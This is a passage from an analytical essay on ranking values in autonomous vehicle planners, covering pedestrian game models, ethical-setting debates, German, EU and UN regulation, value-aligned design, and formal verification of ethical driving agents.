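In that equilibrium, the pedestrian and the occupant-first car both go, and the only outcome in the table for that case is a collision. An occupant-first car therefore hits her with probability 1 − p. At the threshold, this happens in half of all crossings if a = −1 and in one of every eleven if a = −10. The formula gives the share of outsider-first cars at which stepping out becomes worth the risk to her, not the share at which she can cross safely.

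The outcome isn't clearly efficient either. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no alternative makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. At the threshold, the pedestrian expects the same payoff from crossing as from waiting, but both types of car do better if she waits. The equilibrium in which she waits, supposedly the inefficient one, is therefore better for the cars and no worse for her. Above the threshold, she gains by crossing and the cars lose, so neither equilibrium is better for everyone.

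Yoo replies in a footnote that the model covers only dilemmas in which a collision is unavoidable. Under normal conditions, the occupant-first car would obey traffic rules and stop at crossings. Yoo and Slavkovik give the same reply in a newer version of the work, *Bayesian Game-Theoretic Modeling of Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction*.

This reply conflicts with the game, because three of the four entries in the table involve no collision and either side can prevent one by stopping. It also removes the benefit that Yoo claims for the design. Pedestrians decide whether to step out in ordinary traffic, where occupant-first cars won't deter them if the cars reliably stop.

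The occupant-first car's preferences are a deeper problem. Yoo and Slavkovik explain that it treats the inconvenience or delay of yielding as worse than the risk of "a non-severe collision". This puts the occupants' time, not their safety, first, since stopping for a pedestrian rarely endangers them. If the car preferred stopping to a collision, it would rank the outcomes as the outsider-first car does, and the game would have only one type of car. Yoo's preference order makes more sense in another example in the dissertation, where hijackers try to force the car to stop. But the car would then have to distinguish a hijacker from someone crossing the road, and a mistake could kill an innocent person.

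The design also depends on pedestrians not knowing which type of car they face, although both works encourage manufacturers to advertise their cars' ethical principles. Telling buyers is compatible with the model, but putting a visible label on the car is not. With a label, the pedestrian would wait for every occupant-first car, and the collisions in the equilibrium would disappear. A label would therefore be safer than the uncertainty, but it would make the outsider-first cars easy to exploit.

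Real pedestrians may not follow the model. They can watch a car slow down before deciding whether to cross, whereas the players in the game choose once, at the same time. *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* found that the behaviour of human drivers and pedestrians does not match the Nash equilibrium.

### One setting for everyone, or a knob

The game does not specify who decides which car gets which priority. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) proposes letting the passenger decide. The knob's settings would range from altruistic, which favors people outside the car, through impartial, to egoistic, which favors the occupants. The manufacturer would provide the range, and the car would carry out the passenger's choice. This respects people's moral differences and makes it clear who chose the priority. Bonnefon and colleagues had already asked whether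 a buyer who knowingly picks an algorithm is to blame for the harm it causes.

Gogoll and Müller (2017) argue for one mandatory setting instead, because personal settings would probably lead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone's sensible individual choice leaves them all worse off. The overtaking example has this structure. Suppose a person makes one trip in a car that passes a cyclist and another on a bicycle, when a different car passes them. The table adds up the harm to that person in points, first as a car occupant and then as a cyclist.

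| This person's car | Other cars make the wide pass | Other cars make the narrow pass |
|---|---|---|
| Wide pass | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| Narrow pass | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 6 = 7 |

The egoistic setting saves this person 2 points of harm whatever other people choose. But if everyone chooses it, each person suffers 7 points instead of 4. A mandatory wide pass would therefore benefit the same people who would set the knob to egoism.

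The argument is weaker for people who rarely cycle. Someone who never cycles suffers 1 point of harm if all cars make the narrow pass and 3 if all make the wide one. With these numbers, people benefit from the mandatory setting only if they are the cyclist in more than two-sevenths of their passes. For everyone else, the setting has to be justified by fairness to cyclists or by the lower total harm.

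Competition between manufacturers could produce the same result as the knob. Yoo cites an example from Bonnefon and colleagues' later work, in which two companies sell cars that each prevent 80% of road deaths. One company's cars divide the remaining deaths equally between passengers and people outside the car, and the other's divide them nine to one in favor of the passengers. For every hundred deaths before these cars, the second company's cars would kill eighteen people outside the car instead of ten. Buyers would flock to that company, even if none of them wanted pedestrians to die.

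Yoo proposes assigning the two types to buyers at random. That stops buyers from picking the protective car, and Yoo thinks it would also make them less liable for the harm it does. But Yoo would let manufacturers explain a car's principles to buyers who ask. A buyer who learned that the car puts outsiders first could sell it to someone who doesn't ask, then buy another in the hope of getting the protective type.

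People say they would resist a mandatory setting. In the last survey by Bonnefon and colleagues, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 out of 100 without a rule requiring it to minimise casualties and 21 with one. If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, a rule that delays their adoption could cause more deaths than it prevents. The researchers caution that these answers come from early in the public debate and may change. The survey also made the sacrifice of the passenger vivid, and a rule about how much room to leave a cyclist might provoke much less opposition.

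### Sharing the road with every setting

A mixed fleet makes cars harder to predict. If half the cars are outsider-first, each pass in the overtaking example exposes the cyclist to either 1 or 6 points of harm, for an average of 3.5. A cyclist who expects a wide pass may steer around a pothole just as an occupant-first car passes close by. A label on the car would not help, because the car approaches from behind. Cyclists already face some of this uncertainty because human drivers vary too, but giving automated cars a common setting instead of a knob could remove it from those cars.

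The prediction software in other automated cars also has to allow for both types until the choice made by the car ahead is clear, so those cars may leave larger gaps or brake more often. If the two types could signal their priorities by radio, the software could predict what each car would do, but the cyclist would still not know what to expect.

Testing also becomes harder. The safety case, the structured argument that a vehicle is acceptably safe, would have to cover every setting an owner can select. When two cars meet, two settings allow three pairings, and five settings allow fifteen. Testing each setting on its own could miss a dangerous combination, such as an outsider-first car that moves over the centre line for a cyclist while an oncoming occupant-first car stays in its lane without making room.

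A continuous knob is worse, because its positions don't correspond neatly to behaviour. Suppose it sets a weight k on harm to people outside and 1 − k on harm to occupants, and the car minimises the sum. The totals are:

- following: 2.5 − 0.5k
- narrow pass: 1 + 5k
- wide pass: 3 − 2k

The car makes the narrow pass if k is below about 0.27, follows the cyclist if k is between 0.27 and 0.33, and makes the wide pass if k is higher. The impartial setting at 0.5 and the fully altruistic one at 1 produce the same manoeuvre, but a small change in k around 0.3 can switch the manoeuvre twice. A tester who checked only the two ends and the middle of the range would not see the car follow the cyclist. The switching points would be different on another road.

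A mandatory limit on every car, with some choice left inside it, would reduce both problems. If no car may cause more than 5 points of harm to people outside it, the narrow pass is ruled out. An occupant-first car then follows the cyclist, which lowers the cyclist's harm from 6 points to 2. An outsider-first car still makes the wide pass, which causes the cyclist 1 point of harm. In the exchange of roles described above, each person would suffer 4.5 points of harm under universal egoism instead of 7, close to the 4 points under universal altruism. The owner keeps a real choice, but the occupants of an occupant-first car lose some protection, since their harm rises from 1 point to 2.5.

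## Who may set the order of values, and what does the law already fix?

Only someone with the authority to do so can set a limit that binds every car. Germany's parliament used that authority in 2021, when it amended the Road Traffic Act to let driverless cars operate in approved areas.

### What the German statute ranks

Section 1e of the Act lists what such a car's equipment must be able to do. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the bill behind the amendment, has two clauses about human life. If the car must harm one legally protected interest or another, it has to take into account the importance of each, "wobei der Schutz menschlichen Lebens die höchste Priorität besitzt" (with the protection of human life having the highest priority). If it must endanger one life or another, it may apply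 "keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale" (no further weighting by personal characteristics). The Library of Congress's *Germany* (2021), an English summary of the enacted law, reports the same two requirements and gives age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples of personal characteristics.

A designer would translate the main requirements roughly as follows.

| Requirement | Form in a planner | What it leaves open |
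|---|---|---|
| Put human life first when some harm is unavoidable | Top priority in a ranking | The order of everything below life |
| Do not weigh lives by personal characteristics | Prohibited input | Whether the number of people counts |
| Obey the traffic rules for drivers | Constraint | What to do when obeying adds risk |
| Stop safely if the car can continue only by breaking traffic law | Constraint with a fallback | Which way of continuing to suggest to a human |
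| Avoid and reduce harm | Objective | How to compare harm to different people |

The overtaking example is settled by the traffic rules rather than the clauses on human life. Those clauses concern harm that the car can no longer avoid, and even if they applied, they would give no reason to prefer one manoeuvre over another, because both harm columns concern people. Under the traffic rules, following is lawful, so crossing the solid line for the wide pass is not justified. If a rule on passing distance also bans the narrow pass, the car can only follow. Ruling out the wide pass is stricter than Gerdes and Thornton's proposal to treat traffic law as a cost, and it exposes people outside the car to more harm than the wide pass would.

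The result changes if a parked van blocks the lane, because the car can then continue only by breaking the law. Under the bill, the car must stop safely, suggest a manoeuvre and send a human supervisor the data needed to approve or reject it. The car must refuse any order from the supervisor that would endanger anyone. The supervisor therefore settles the conflict between obeying the law and making progress, but cannot override the car's safety check.

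The ban on personal characteristics is easy to build into a planner, but it does not guarantee equal treatment. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, points out that current systems cannot reliably recognise age or sex. They may still disadvantage children, because smaller objects are harder for sensors to detect, and they may miss members of groups that are rare in the training data. Developers can find such gaps only by comparing detection rates between groups, so they need to keep these characteristics in the tests while excluding them from the planner's weighing. The clause's wording also seems to let a car slow down near a child because children move unpredictably, since the car would be predicting movement and not judging whose life counts for more.

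The Munich planner gives less weight to a person's risk if that person has broken a rule. It is less clear whether the ban covers distinctions based on conduct like this, because breaking a rule is not obviously a personal characteristic in the way that age is.

### Genuine dilemmas

The clauses on human life follow the findings of the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the German transport minister had appointed. *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, the Technical University of Munich's interview with its member of the Commission, says that fourteen philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and consumer advocates spent ten months on the subject. The Commission held that genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another, depend too much on the situation to be standardised. The bill's explanatory notes similarly state that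 rules for individual dilemmas would always have gaps, so the law should set only a general framework for programmers.

The statute nevertheless has a clause for this case, a choice between one life and another. The two positions are compatible because the clause prohibits certain reasons for the choice without determining the choice itself. If a car must hit one of two people, it may not choose the older one because of age, but the clause does not determine whom it hits. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* refers to the act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas and questions Germany's aim of providing a model for other countries.

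A designer can still specify how the car ranks interests below human life, such as animals and property, and what it does by default when every path ends in harm. A default is unavoidable, because a car without a rule for dilemmas will still do something in one. The designer can also keep the car off difficult roads. The bill's notes suggest that unguarded level crossings might have to stay outside the approved area if the car cannot obey the traffic rules there. Most importantly, the designer decides how the car divides small risks between people in ordinary manoeuvres, which are not dilemmas in the Commission's sense.

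### UN, EU and UK rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must run a safety management system and use a safety case to show that their cars pose no unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a parallel proposal that would also require simulation, track and road tests, and monitoring after deployment.

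"No unreasonable risk" describes a level of safety, and cars with different value orders can reach the same level. Suppose a regulator approved any car whose manoeuvres cause at most 5 points of harm in total. Following the cyclist causes 4.5 points and the wide pass causes 4. A car that puts the law first and a car that puts people outside the car first could therefore both qualify, although they would treat the cyclist differently.

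An older UN regulation, R157, is more specific about emergencies. It covers automated lane keeping, in which a human must be ready to take over. As Hölzer summarises it, the car may swerve to avoid a collision only under three conditions:

- Swerving is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users.
- It does not cause a collision with anyone else in the car's predicted path.
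- It does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

If the comparison with braking applies to each group separately, the swerve must not leave the occupants or anyone else worse off than braking would, so the regulator never has to rank the groups. The choice of default then matters a great deal. If the same test applied to overtaking, with following as the default, the narrow pass would fail because it is worse for people outside, and the wide pass because it raises the harm to the occupants from 2.5 points to 3. The wide pass would qualify if the regulator compared total harm instead.

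Hölzer argues that R157 and the German act both aim to minimise harm, so a car may swerve only if it can predict the outcome well enough. Until cars can do that, he wants braking to be the default in crashes. He works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, and his rule would spare manufacturers a difficult certification problem, but his argument from uncertainty is sound. It applies only to imminent crashes, as does Davnall's similar argument.

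The EU's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, come closer to setting an order of values. As adopted in 2022, they also ban weighting lives by personal characteristics, and they forbid ranking the protection of people outside the car below that of people inside. The rules therefore don't allow putting occupants first in emergencies, but they do allow putting people outside first or treating both groups equally.

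In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This sets a level of safety, so any ranking of values would have to come from the statement itself or from later regulations.

### Finding conflicts at design time

Since these rules leave much of the order open, manufacturers have to decide the rest. The main standard on ethical design, IEEE 7000 (adopted by ISO as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000), sets out a process. Developers identify the people affected by a system, find out which values matter to them, and turn those values into requirements. Because the standard governs the process and not the result, two manufacturers could both comply and still rank the cyclist and the passengers differently.

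Rakow and colleagues, whose definition of a value conflict appeared at the start, offer a more formal way to do this work, called conflict-sensitive design. It builds on an existing model from game theory in which each agent has a set of possible actions, goals in order of priority, and beliefs that may be false. An agent is in conflict when, given its beliefs, no strategy clearly satisfies its goals better than the others. A conflict may exist only in the agent's beliefs, for example when a car predicts that a cyclist will block the lane for a kilometre but the cyclist is about to turn off.

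Rakow and colleagues include values by adding an imaginary second agent whose goals are the car's moral and social obligations. This agent cannot block the car, so the car can always ignore it. It is hard to say how often the car may do so before it counts as misaligned. Rakow and colleagues suggest patterns such as putting the environment before efficiency for more than half of the distance driven. A similar pattern for cyclists would let the car neglect them for the rest of the distance. Svegliato and colleagues' limit on average penalties has the same weakness.

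Developers start with cautious assumptions about people's values and build a simple model of how the car and the people around it interact. They then look for conflicts using simulation or *reachability analysis*, a systematic search through the states the model can reach. They show the conflicts to the people concerned, revise the model and search again. In the example of a car overtaking cyclists, the search finds legal passes that still cause discomfort, and cyclists might explain that spray or noise adds to it.

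Once developers have found a conflict, they can change the car's beliefs, its available actions or its goals. For close passes, they could improve detection of a cyclist's discomfort, ban the manoeuvre or give less weight to arriving quickly. In the overtaking example, banning the narrow pass protects the cyclist but leaves a conflict between following and the wide pass. Longer-range sensors might lower the occupants' harm in the wide pass from 3 points to 2.5. The wide pass would then be at least as good as following on everything except the solid line. An operator could also avoid the conflict by keeping the car off such roads.

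For conflicts that remain, Rakow and colleagues propose a *value-aligned operational design domain*. An ordinary operational design domain specifies the roads, weather and speeds in which a car can drive safely. The value-aligned version also specifies which goals the car may sacrifice on its own authority, and in what order. It sets conditions for entering, staying in and leaving the domain, with a required level of confidence for entering and leaving.

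In the motorway example, the car may trade emissions, travel time and smooth traffic flow against one another. It can enter the domain only if it does not plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds. The driver has accepted a journey up to 20% longer, so if the car is 85% confident that it will exceed this limit, it asks the driver what to do. If it is 70% confident that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it hands over control. The three goals start out unranked, and the car resolves trade-offs between them by "situational judgement", so something outside the published order makes the choice, as with an incomplete rulebook.

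A similar domain could let the car behind the cyclist trade delay against comfort, but not the solid line against anyone's safety. When the delay passed a set limit, the car would refer the decision to overtake to someone else. It can keep following the cyclist while it waits for an answer, but in an emergency it would need a prepared fallback. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), an article by the same researchers, suggests referring such decisions to a passenger or a fleet management system. The passenger is a poor choice here because they suffer the delay while the cyclist bears much of the risk.

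So far, Rakow and colleagues have presented worked examples and a proposed architecture, but not an implementation or a road test. They acknowledge that many design steps are not yet automated. They also leave open how to decide in real time and how to define a moral failure.

### Manufacturer, regulator or public

German law already divides this authority. Parliament sets the top priority, the manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets section 1e, a federal agency approves the vehicle, and a state authority then approves the area where it drives. According to *Robotaxis in Deutschland* (Kizilirmak, 2026), driverless services in Germany are still mostly in trials, so there is little experience of how these bodies handle conflicts between values.

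Manufacturers know best what their cars can detect and do, but they answer mainly to their customers, who do not include the cyclist. Liability after a crash gives manufacturers a reason to be careful, but an investigator may struggle to determine which value took priority in the car's decision. The German bill requires operators to store data such as position, speed and acceleration after accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves. The required data do not include the planner's scores for the manoeuvres it rejected.

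A regulator can require such records, and voters can hold the government behind it to account. The German Ethics Commission also made the public sector responsible for guaranteeing safety through official licensing and monitoring, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Clarity for the Automated Vehicle Ethics Debate*. France's National Pilot Committee for Digital Ethics (2022) recommended allowing only predetermined, standardised and certified driving modes, which would rule out a freely adjustable ethical knob.

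Public consultation could make a regulator's choice more legitimate, but people's answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. Hölzer describes a study by Bigman and Gray in which 79.7% of participants preferred to save people of high social status when they had to choose. Only 12.7% preferred this when they could also choose equal treatment. In a 2025 book on regulating these dilemmas, Paulo and Kirchmair cite the same study as showing that, even with that option, 81.6% would save the larger group and 17.9% would choose equality. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and found that these two figures appear to be reversed. If he is right, the study contradicts what the book presents as perhaps its most important finding.

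Paulo and Kirchmair look for policies that fit both public preferences and established moral theories, rather than simply following the majority, and use human rights to break ties. On age, for example, they find both the public and the theories divided, so they use the right to equality to reject favouring the young. Hölzer replies that human rights may rule out unacceptable policies without showing which of the rest to choose. This applies to the cyclist case, where a right to equal treatment does not determine whether the car should follow or make the wide pass.

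The case for having a regulator or parliament set the order of values is strongest when making one group safer makes another less safe, because some of the people at risk never chose the product. Manufacturers can reasonably decide how to trade comfort against arrival time. Consultation is useful for both kinds of decision if the questions describe small risks and realistic manoeuvres instead of certain deaths.

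National regulators cannot make cars consistent across borders on their own. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) presents the UN regulation as a way to prevent fragmented national approaches. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), Bitkom, the German digital industry association, wants EU-wide approval of both operations and operating areas, a change that would suit its members. Hölzer, however, asks whether cultural differences in moral judgement call for country-specific versions of the software.

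Even if every country adopted the same order of values, with the law first and people outside the car second, cars would not drive the same way everywhere, because traffic laws differ. A car would cross a solid line to pass a slow cyclist with plenty of room in a country that allows it, but would stay behind the cyclist in one that forbids it.

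## What can be verified when values are kept apart?

A regulator who ranks values still needs evidence that a car follows the ranking. Separate modules should make that evidence easier to produce, because an engineer can examine a small program that deals only with solid road lines more thoroughly than a whole planner. But people who call a car's ethics "verified" may mean any of four things.

| Claim | In the overtaking example | How far proof can reach |
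|---|---|---|
| The module implements its principle | The law module never approves time over the solid line | All the way, for the program and inputs in the model |
| The modules together always return a manoeuvre | The car always has something it may do, whatever the traffic does | All the way for a finite set of cases, or if a fallback is always available |
| The manoeuvre is physically safe | The car does not touch the cyclist | Only under assumptions about sensors, brakes and other people |
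| The principle is right | People outside the car should come first | Not at all, though proof can expose consequences that nobody intended |

### A house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, distinguish proof that a reasoner follows its theory from evidence that it has the right rules. A smart home that Dennis and a team had programmed with the doctrine of double effect suggests that rules can be wrong even when the people affected have read and approved them.

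In their example, a fire breaks out at night. The house can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. Having the lights on counts as −1, because they use electricity, and people being safe counts as 10. People can leave only if they can see, so the house should do both, for a total of 9. But the doctrine forbids using a bad effect to reach a good one, and people need the lights to find the door, so the house left everyone inside. The rules looked straightforward, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have missed the problem. The original team couldn't agree on a repair, though they now lean towards treating electricity use as a side effect of the lights, rather than as part of the means of evacuation.

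The simplified model in the paper seems to have further faults. It lists the lights being on as an intended effect, and a separate condition forbids intending anything with a negative value. At least one intended effect must also have a positive value, but the model gives no value to people leaving the house, which is the only intended effect of the evacuation. If a missing value counts as zero, the repaired model would still rule out the evacuation.

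Dennis and Fisher write down what the system should do in particular scenarios and check that it does. They tried to verify, for example, that the system always evacuates the house in a fire, whatever the time of day. This catches bad rules that readers missed, but only in scenarios somebody thought to write down.

### Checking every run of an agent

*Model checking* searches every possible run of a program, or of a simplified model of it, for one that breaks a stated property, whereas a test runs the program on only some inputs. The method suits a *rational agent*, which is software that selects plans from explicit beliefs and goals. Each plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of actions. A car's agent might have the goal of getting past a cyclist and a plan to pull out if it believes the oncoming lane is clear.

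In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied model checking to an agent that flies an unmanned aircraft. The agent normally uses plans that obey the Rules of the Air. If it has no suitable plan, or its plan fails, the agent requests new plans from a separate planner, each labelled with the ethical concerns that plan might breach. The agent compares these plans lexicographically, starting with the most serious breaches, and does not consider how badly a plan breaches each concern.

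In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left and damage itself and the runway lights, turn right and risk hitting a member of staff, or continue towards a manned aircraft. The paper's text ranks collision with the manned aircraft as most serious, at 4, and damage to the unmanned one as least serious, at 1, but the printed program reverses the four ranks. Under the paper's own definition, the reversed ranks would send the aircraft straight on. The agent reportedly turned left, so the reversal is probably a slip in the listing, but a proof that the agent follows its ranking would succeed with either set of ranks.

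The team ran the model checker on another scenario, in which an intruder flies at the aircraft head-on and the turn to the right that the rules require does not help. The checker let the intruder appear or vanish at any moment, so that plans succeeded or failed in every possible order. For each concern φ, it confirmed that

□(B concern(φ) → B others_violate(Φ))

Here □ means "at every moment", B means "the agent believes", and Φ lists φ and all concerns at least as serious. In words, if the chosen plan breaches a concern, every plan the agent has not yet tried breaches one at least as serious. The same four researchers returned to the method in a 2016 journal article. According to Dennis and Fisher's summary, an ethical policy in that article puts all the principles in one ranking, with ties allowed.

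Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021), in *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, applied the technique to a car at a road junction. They programmed three of the fourteen junction rules in the UK Highway Code. These three cover watching for people crossing, stopping at stop signs and giving way. They checked eighteen properties on a design model with clocks and twelve more on the agent program itself. Each check on the design model took a hundredth of a second or less.

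| Agent program | Main property | States explored | Time per property | Assumptions about perception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmanned aircraft | No untried plan is more ethical than the chosen one | 54 | 21–25 seconds | The planner labels every plan correctly |
| Car at a junction | The car enters only if it believes that nobody is in the way and the gap is safe | 703 | 6–10 seconds | Random reports of signs, road users and gaps, which the agent believes |

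Both properties concern what the agent believes. If a real camera missed a pedestrian, the car would enter the junction believing it was clear, and the property would still hold. The junction model also leaves out speed, trajectories and collision avoidance, and its time limits come from the researchers, not the Highway Code. In a workshop talk, Fisher said verifying an agent establishes "what it tries to do and why it decided to try", not what the system does.

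*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) models a robot on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. Two people each have a 50% chance per step of moving towards the hole. An ethical governor simulates each of the robot's possible moves and keeps those that are best for the people. The robot can then divert a person by moving into their path.

The researchers proved that the robot always reached its destination. They couldn't prove that nobody fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. They did prove that a person never fell in if the robot believed that the person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them. This result depended on the layout of the grid. When both people were in danger at once, the robot would be expected to abandon one, but the hole always blocked its way to the same person. The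 researchers note that a different rule for choosing between equally good moves would have changed the result. In an earlier experiment with physical robots standing in for people, the rescuer saved at least one person in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

Simulation can include more physics than a grid, but it covers fewer cases. Millan Blanquel (2021), in *Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios*, gave a simulated car five ethical theories, each with its own ranking of eight concerns. In one scenario, the car turned left under all five. In another, the utilitarian agent drove straight on and harmed one person, while the Kantian and altruist agents turned left. Such tests can show that two theories differ, but they can't rule out something worse in an untested scenario.

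### Why module proofs do not add up

Suppose engineers have proved that each of three modules always approves at least one manoeuvre and never approves one that endangers the people that module protects. The car is halfway through a wide pass, and another driver has pulled out behind it, when an oncoming lorry appears.

| Manoeuvre | Cyclist's module | Oncoming-traffic module | Following-traffic module |
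|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the pass | Approves | Rejects | Approves |
| Move back in at once | Rejects | Approves | Approves |
| Brake and drop back | Approves | Approves | Rejects |

Each of the three modules meets its specification, and any two of them permit at least one manoeuvre in common, so the modules would pass every test singly and in pairs. But there is no manoeuvre that all three allow, so the car has no permitted manoeuvre even though no module contains a fault.

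Engineers can sometimes combine proofs by writing down what each module assumes about the others and what it guarantees, then proving that the guarantees cover the assumptions. In this case, the missing guarantee is that the car pulls out only if an approved manoeuvre will remain available until the pass is over. None of the three modules can provide that alone, because it depends on all of them.

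Checking the modules together instead takes much longer as their number grows. The junction agent had 703 states, so three independent modules of that size could have up to 703³, or about 347 million, joint states. At a hundred states a second, roughly the pace of the junction study, checking one property across all of them would take about 40 days. Model checkers can often skip equivalent states, but adding modules still multiplies the number of combinations.

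Modules that share predictions can also all be wrong at once, as the three voting reasoners were about the misplaced cyclist. If three modules each miss a danger once in a thousand cases and their errors are independent, all three miss it once in a billion cases. If they share perception software that overlooks the cyclist once in ten thousand cases, all three miss the cyclist at least that often, which is 100,000 times the rate for independent errors.

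Timing guarantees also change when modules depend on each other. Three modules may each be proven to finish within 100 milliseconds, but if each needs the previous one's output, the final result can take 300 milliseconds. By then, a car and a lorry approaching each other at a combined 30 metres per second are 9 metres closer than in the first module's data.

One module's decision can also invalidate another's prediction. Suppose the car has to gain 20 metres on the cyclist to complete a pass. The law module allows the pass because the car, moving 5 metres per second faster than the cyclist, would be over the line for four seconds. The cyclist's module then reduces the speed difference to 4 metres per second to make the pass less frightening. The pass now takes five seconds, so the law module cancels it while the car is beside the cyclist.

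Some conflicts arise because nobody compared two sets of rules. Dennis and colleagues assume that their aircraft is always in exactly one context, such as taxiing or landing, and that each context has a complete ranking of concerns. They acknowledge that overlapping contexts would leave some concerns unranked. For a car, one ranking might cover roadworks and mention workers, while another covers school streets and mentions children. Each could be complete and verified for its own context, but neither would rank workers against children at roadworks outside a school.

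Even a fully verified ethical module may not control the car. In *An Agent-based architecture with support to Ethical Decisions*, Alves, Dennis and Fisher propose a separate ethical agent that advises the driving agent. It gives 10 points to a plan that keeps road users or passengers safe and 9 to one that obeys the traffic rules. If a pedestrian hurries across while the car has a green light, braking scores 10 and driving on scores 9, so the ethical agent recommends braking. If another car is close behind, both plans score 10, and the agent prompts a human to take over, who may have very little time to do so.

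The driving agent may ask for other options or dismiss the ethical agent's advice, so a proof about the ethical agent would establish only what it recommends. The team would have to verify the driving agent's response separately. The architecture is still a proposal, but the researchers plan to implement it in the language they used for the junction agent and to check, for instance, whether a given recommendation always leads to the road user being safe.

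### A checker with a veto

Many developers try to ensure physical safety by placing an independent checker between the planner and the controls. The planner can then be complicated, or even partly wrong, because the checker, a much simpler program, can block its plans.

The usual argument for such a checker works by induction. The car starts with a stored trajectory that brings it to a safe stop. In each cycle, the checker accepts the planner's next step only if the car could still stop safely after taking it, and then stores the new stopping trajectory. Otherwise, the car follows the old one. The car therefore always has a safe stop available, whatever the planner proposes, whereas a set of separate moral modules doesn't guarantee that the car has any manoeuvre available. The argument has to assume limits on what other road users can do, since no stop is safe if a lorry may swerve across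 the road at any moment.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, supplies such limits. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed it in 2017. Its five rules tell a car not to hit the vehicle ahead, not to cut in recklessly, not to insist on its right of way, to be careful where its view is limited, and to avoid any crash that it can avoid without causing another. The model turns these into formulas. A car must keep at least this distance from the vehicle ahead:

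d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

If the result is negative, d is zero. The rear car's speed is v_r, the front vehicle's speed is v_f, and the rear car's reaction time is ρ. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during its reaction time, and then brakes at b or harder. The front vehicle brakes at no more than B. The formula allows for the worst combination within these limits.

Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches a cyclist riding at 5, with ρ = 0.5 seconds and a = 2, b = 4 and B = 6 metres per second squared. The car needs a distance of about 38 metres. If its designers commit it to braking at 8 metres per second squared instead of 4, it needs about 22 metres.

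RSS guarantees that the car will never cause a crash, under the model's own definition of blame and provided that its assumptions hold. The car can still be in a crash that others cause. Censi and colleagues claim that a rulebook "fully captures" this concept if it ranks collisions that are the car's fault as worse than collisions that others cause. This ranking captures the priority, but the planner still needs something like the distance formula to work out whose fault a collision would be.

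### Who pays for a veto

Vetoing a dangerous manoeuvre can shift harm from one group to another, so a veto isn't always neutral between values, even though it leaves the planner to choose among the remaining manoeuvres. If the checker vetoes the wide pass in the overtaking example because the car can't see far enough down the oncoming lane, a planner that prioritises the safety of people outside the car will follow the cyclist, which raises the harm to people outside from 1 point to 2. A planner that adds the four columns with weights of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 will make the narrow pass, which raises it to 6. The veto reduces harm to the occupants but increases harm to the cyclist, unless the checker also enforces a passing distance.

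Braking has a similar effect on people behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres apart, and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the car in front brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the two stop almost 7 metres apart. If it brakes at 8, the other car hits it at about 9 metres per second. RSS would blame the driver behind for following too closely, but a child in the back seat of either car could still be hurt. The 22-metre distance from the cyclist was enough only because the designers were willing to have the car brake this hard.

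Defenders of vetoes can fairly argue that people disagree less about avoiding collisions than about any other value. A checker is close to neutral if it vetoes only manoeuvres that nobody would defend, such as driving into a visible pedestrian when the car could stop gently. It becomes less neutral as designers extend its rules to cover uncertain dangers, safety margins and harder stops. The thresholds in those rules need the same public scrutiny as the planner's weights, even if they are in a module labelled "safety".

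### What safety standards ask for

Car makers already follow standards that govern this kind of evidence. ISO 26262 covers *functional safety*, meaning hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. It grades each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how well the people involved could control it. The grade determines how rigorous the development must be but not whose safety comes first, so a manufacturer could develop an occupant-first rule and an outsider-first rule to the same standard.

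ISO 26262 lets developers split a demanding safety requirement between redundant parts, so that each part needs a lower grade, but only if the parts are sufficiently independent. Modules for different values rarely qualify. The cyclist's module and the passengers' module do different jobs, so neither can take over when the other fails, and they usually share perception. Separation helps more with another of the standard's requirements, *freedom from interference*, under which a fault in a comfort module must not corrupt the safety module's memory or use up its computing time. Engineers can enforce this more easily if the two modules are separate programs.

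The standard requires developers to determine how much time the car has between a fault and a possible accident. The car must detect the fault and reach a safe state within that time. Developers therefore need a proven worst-case response time or a separate timer that triggers a fallback, because a controller that is fast on average or usually meets its deadline can still miss it.

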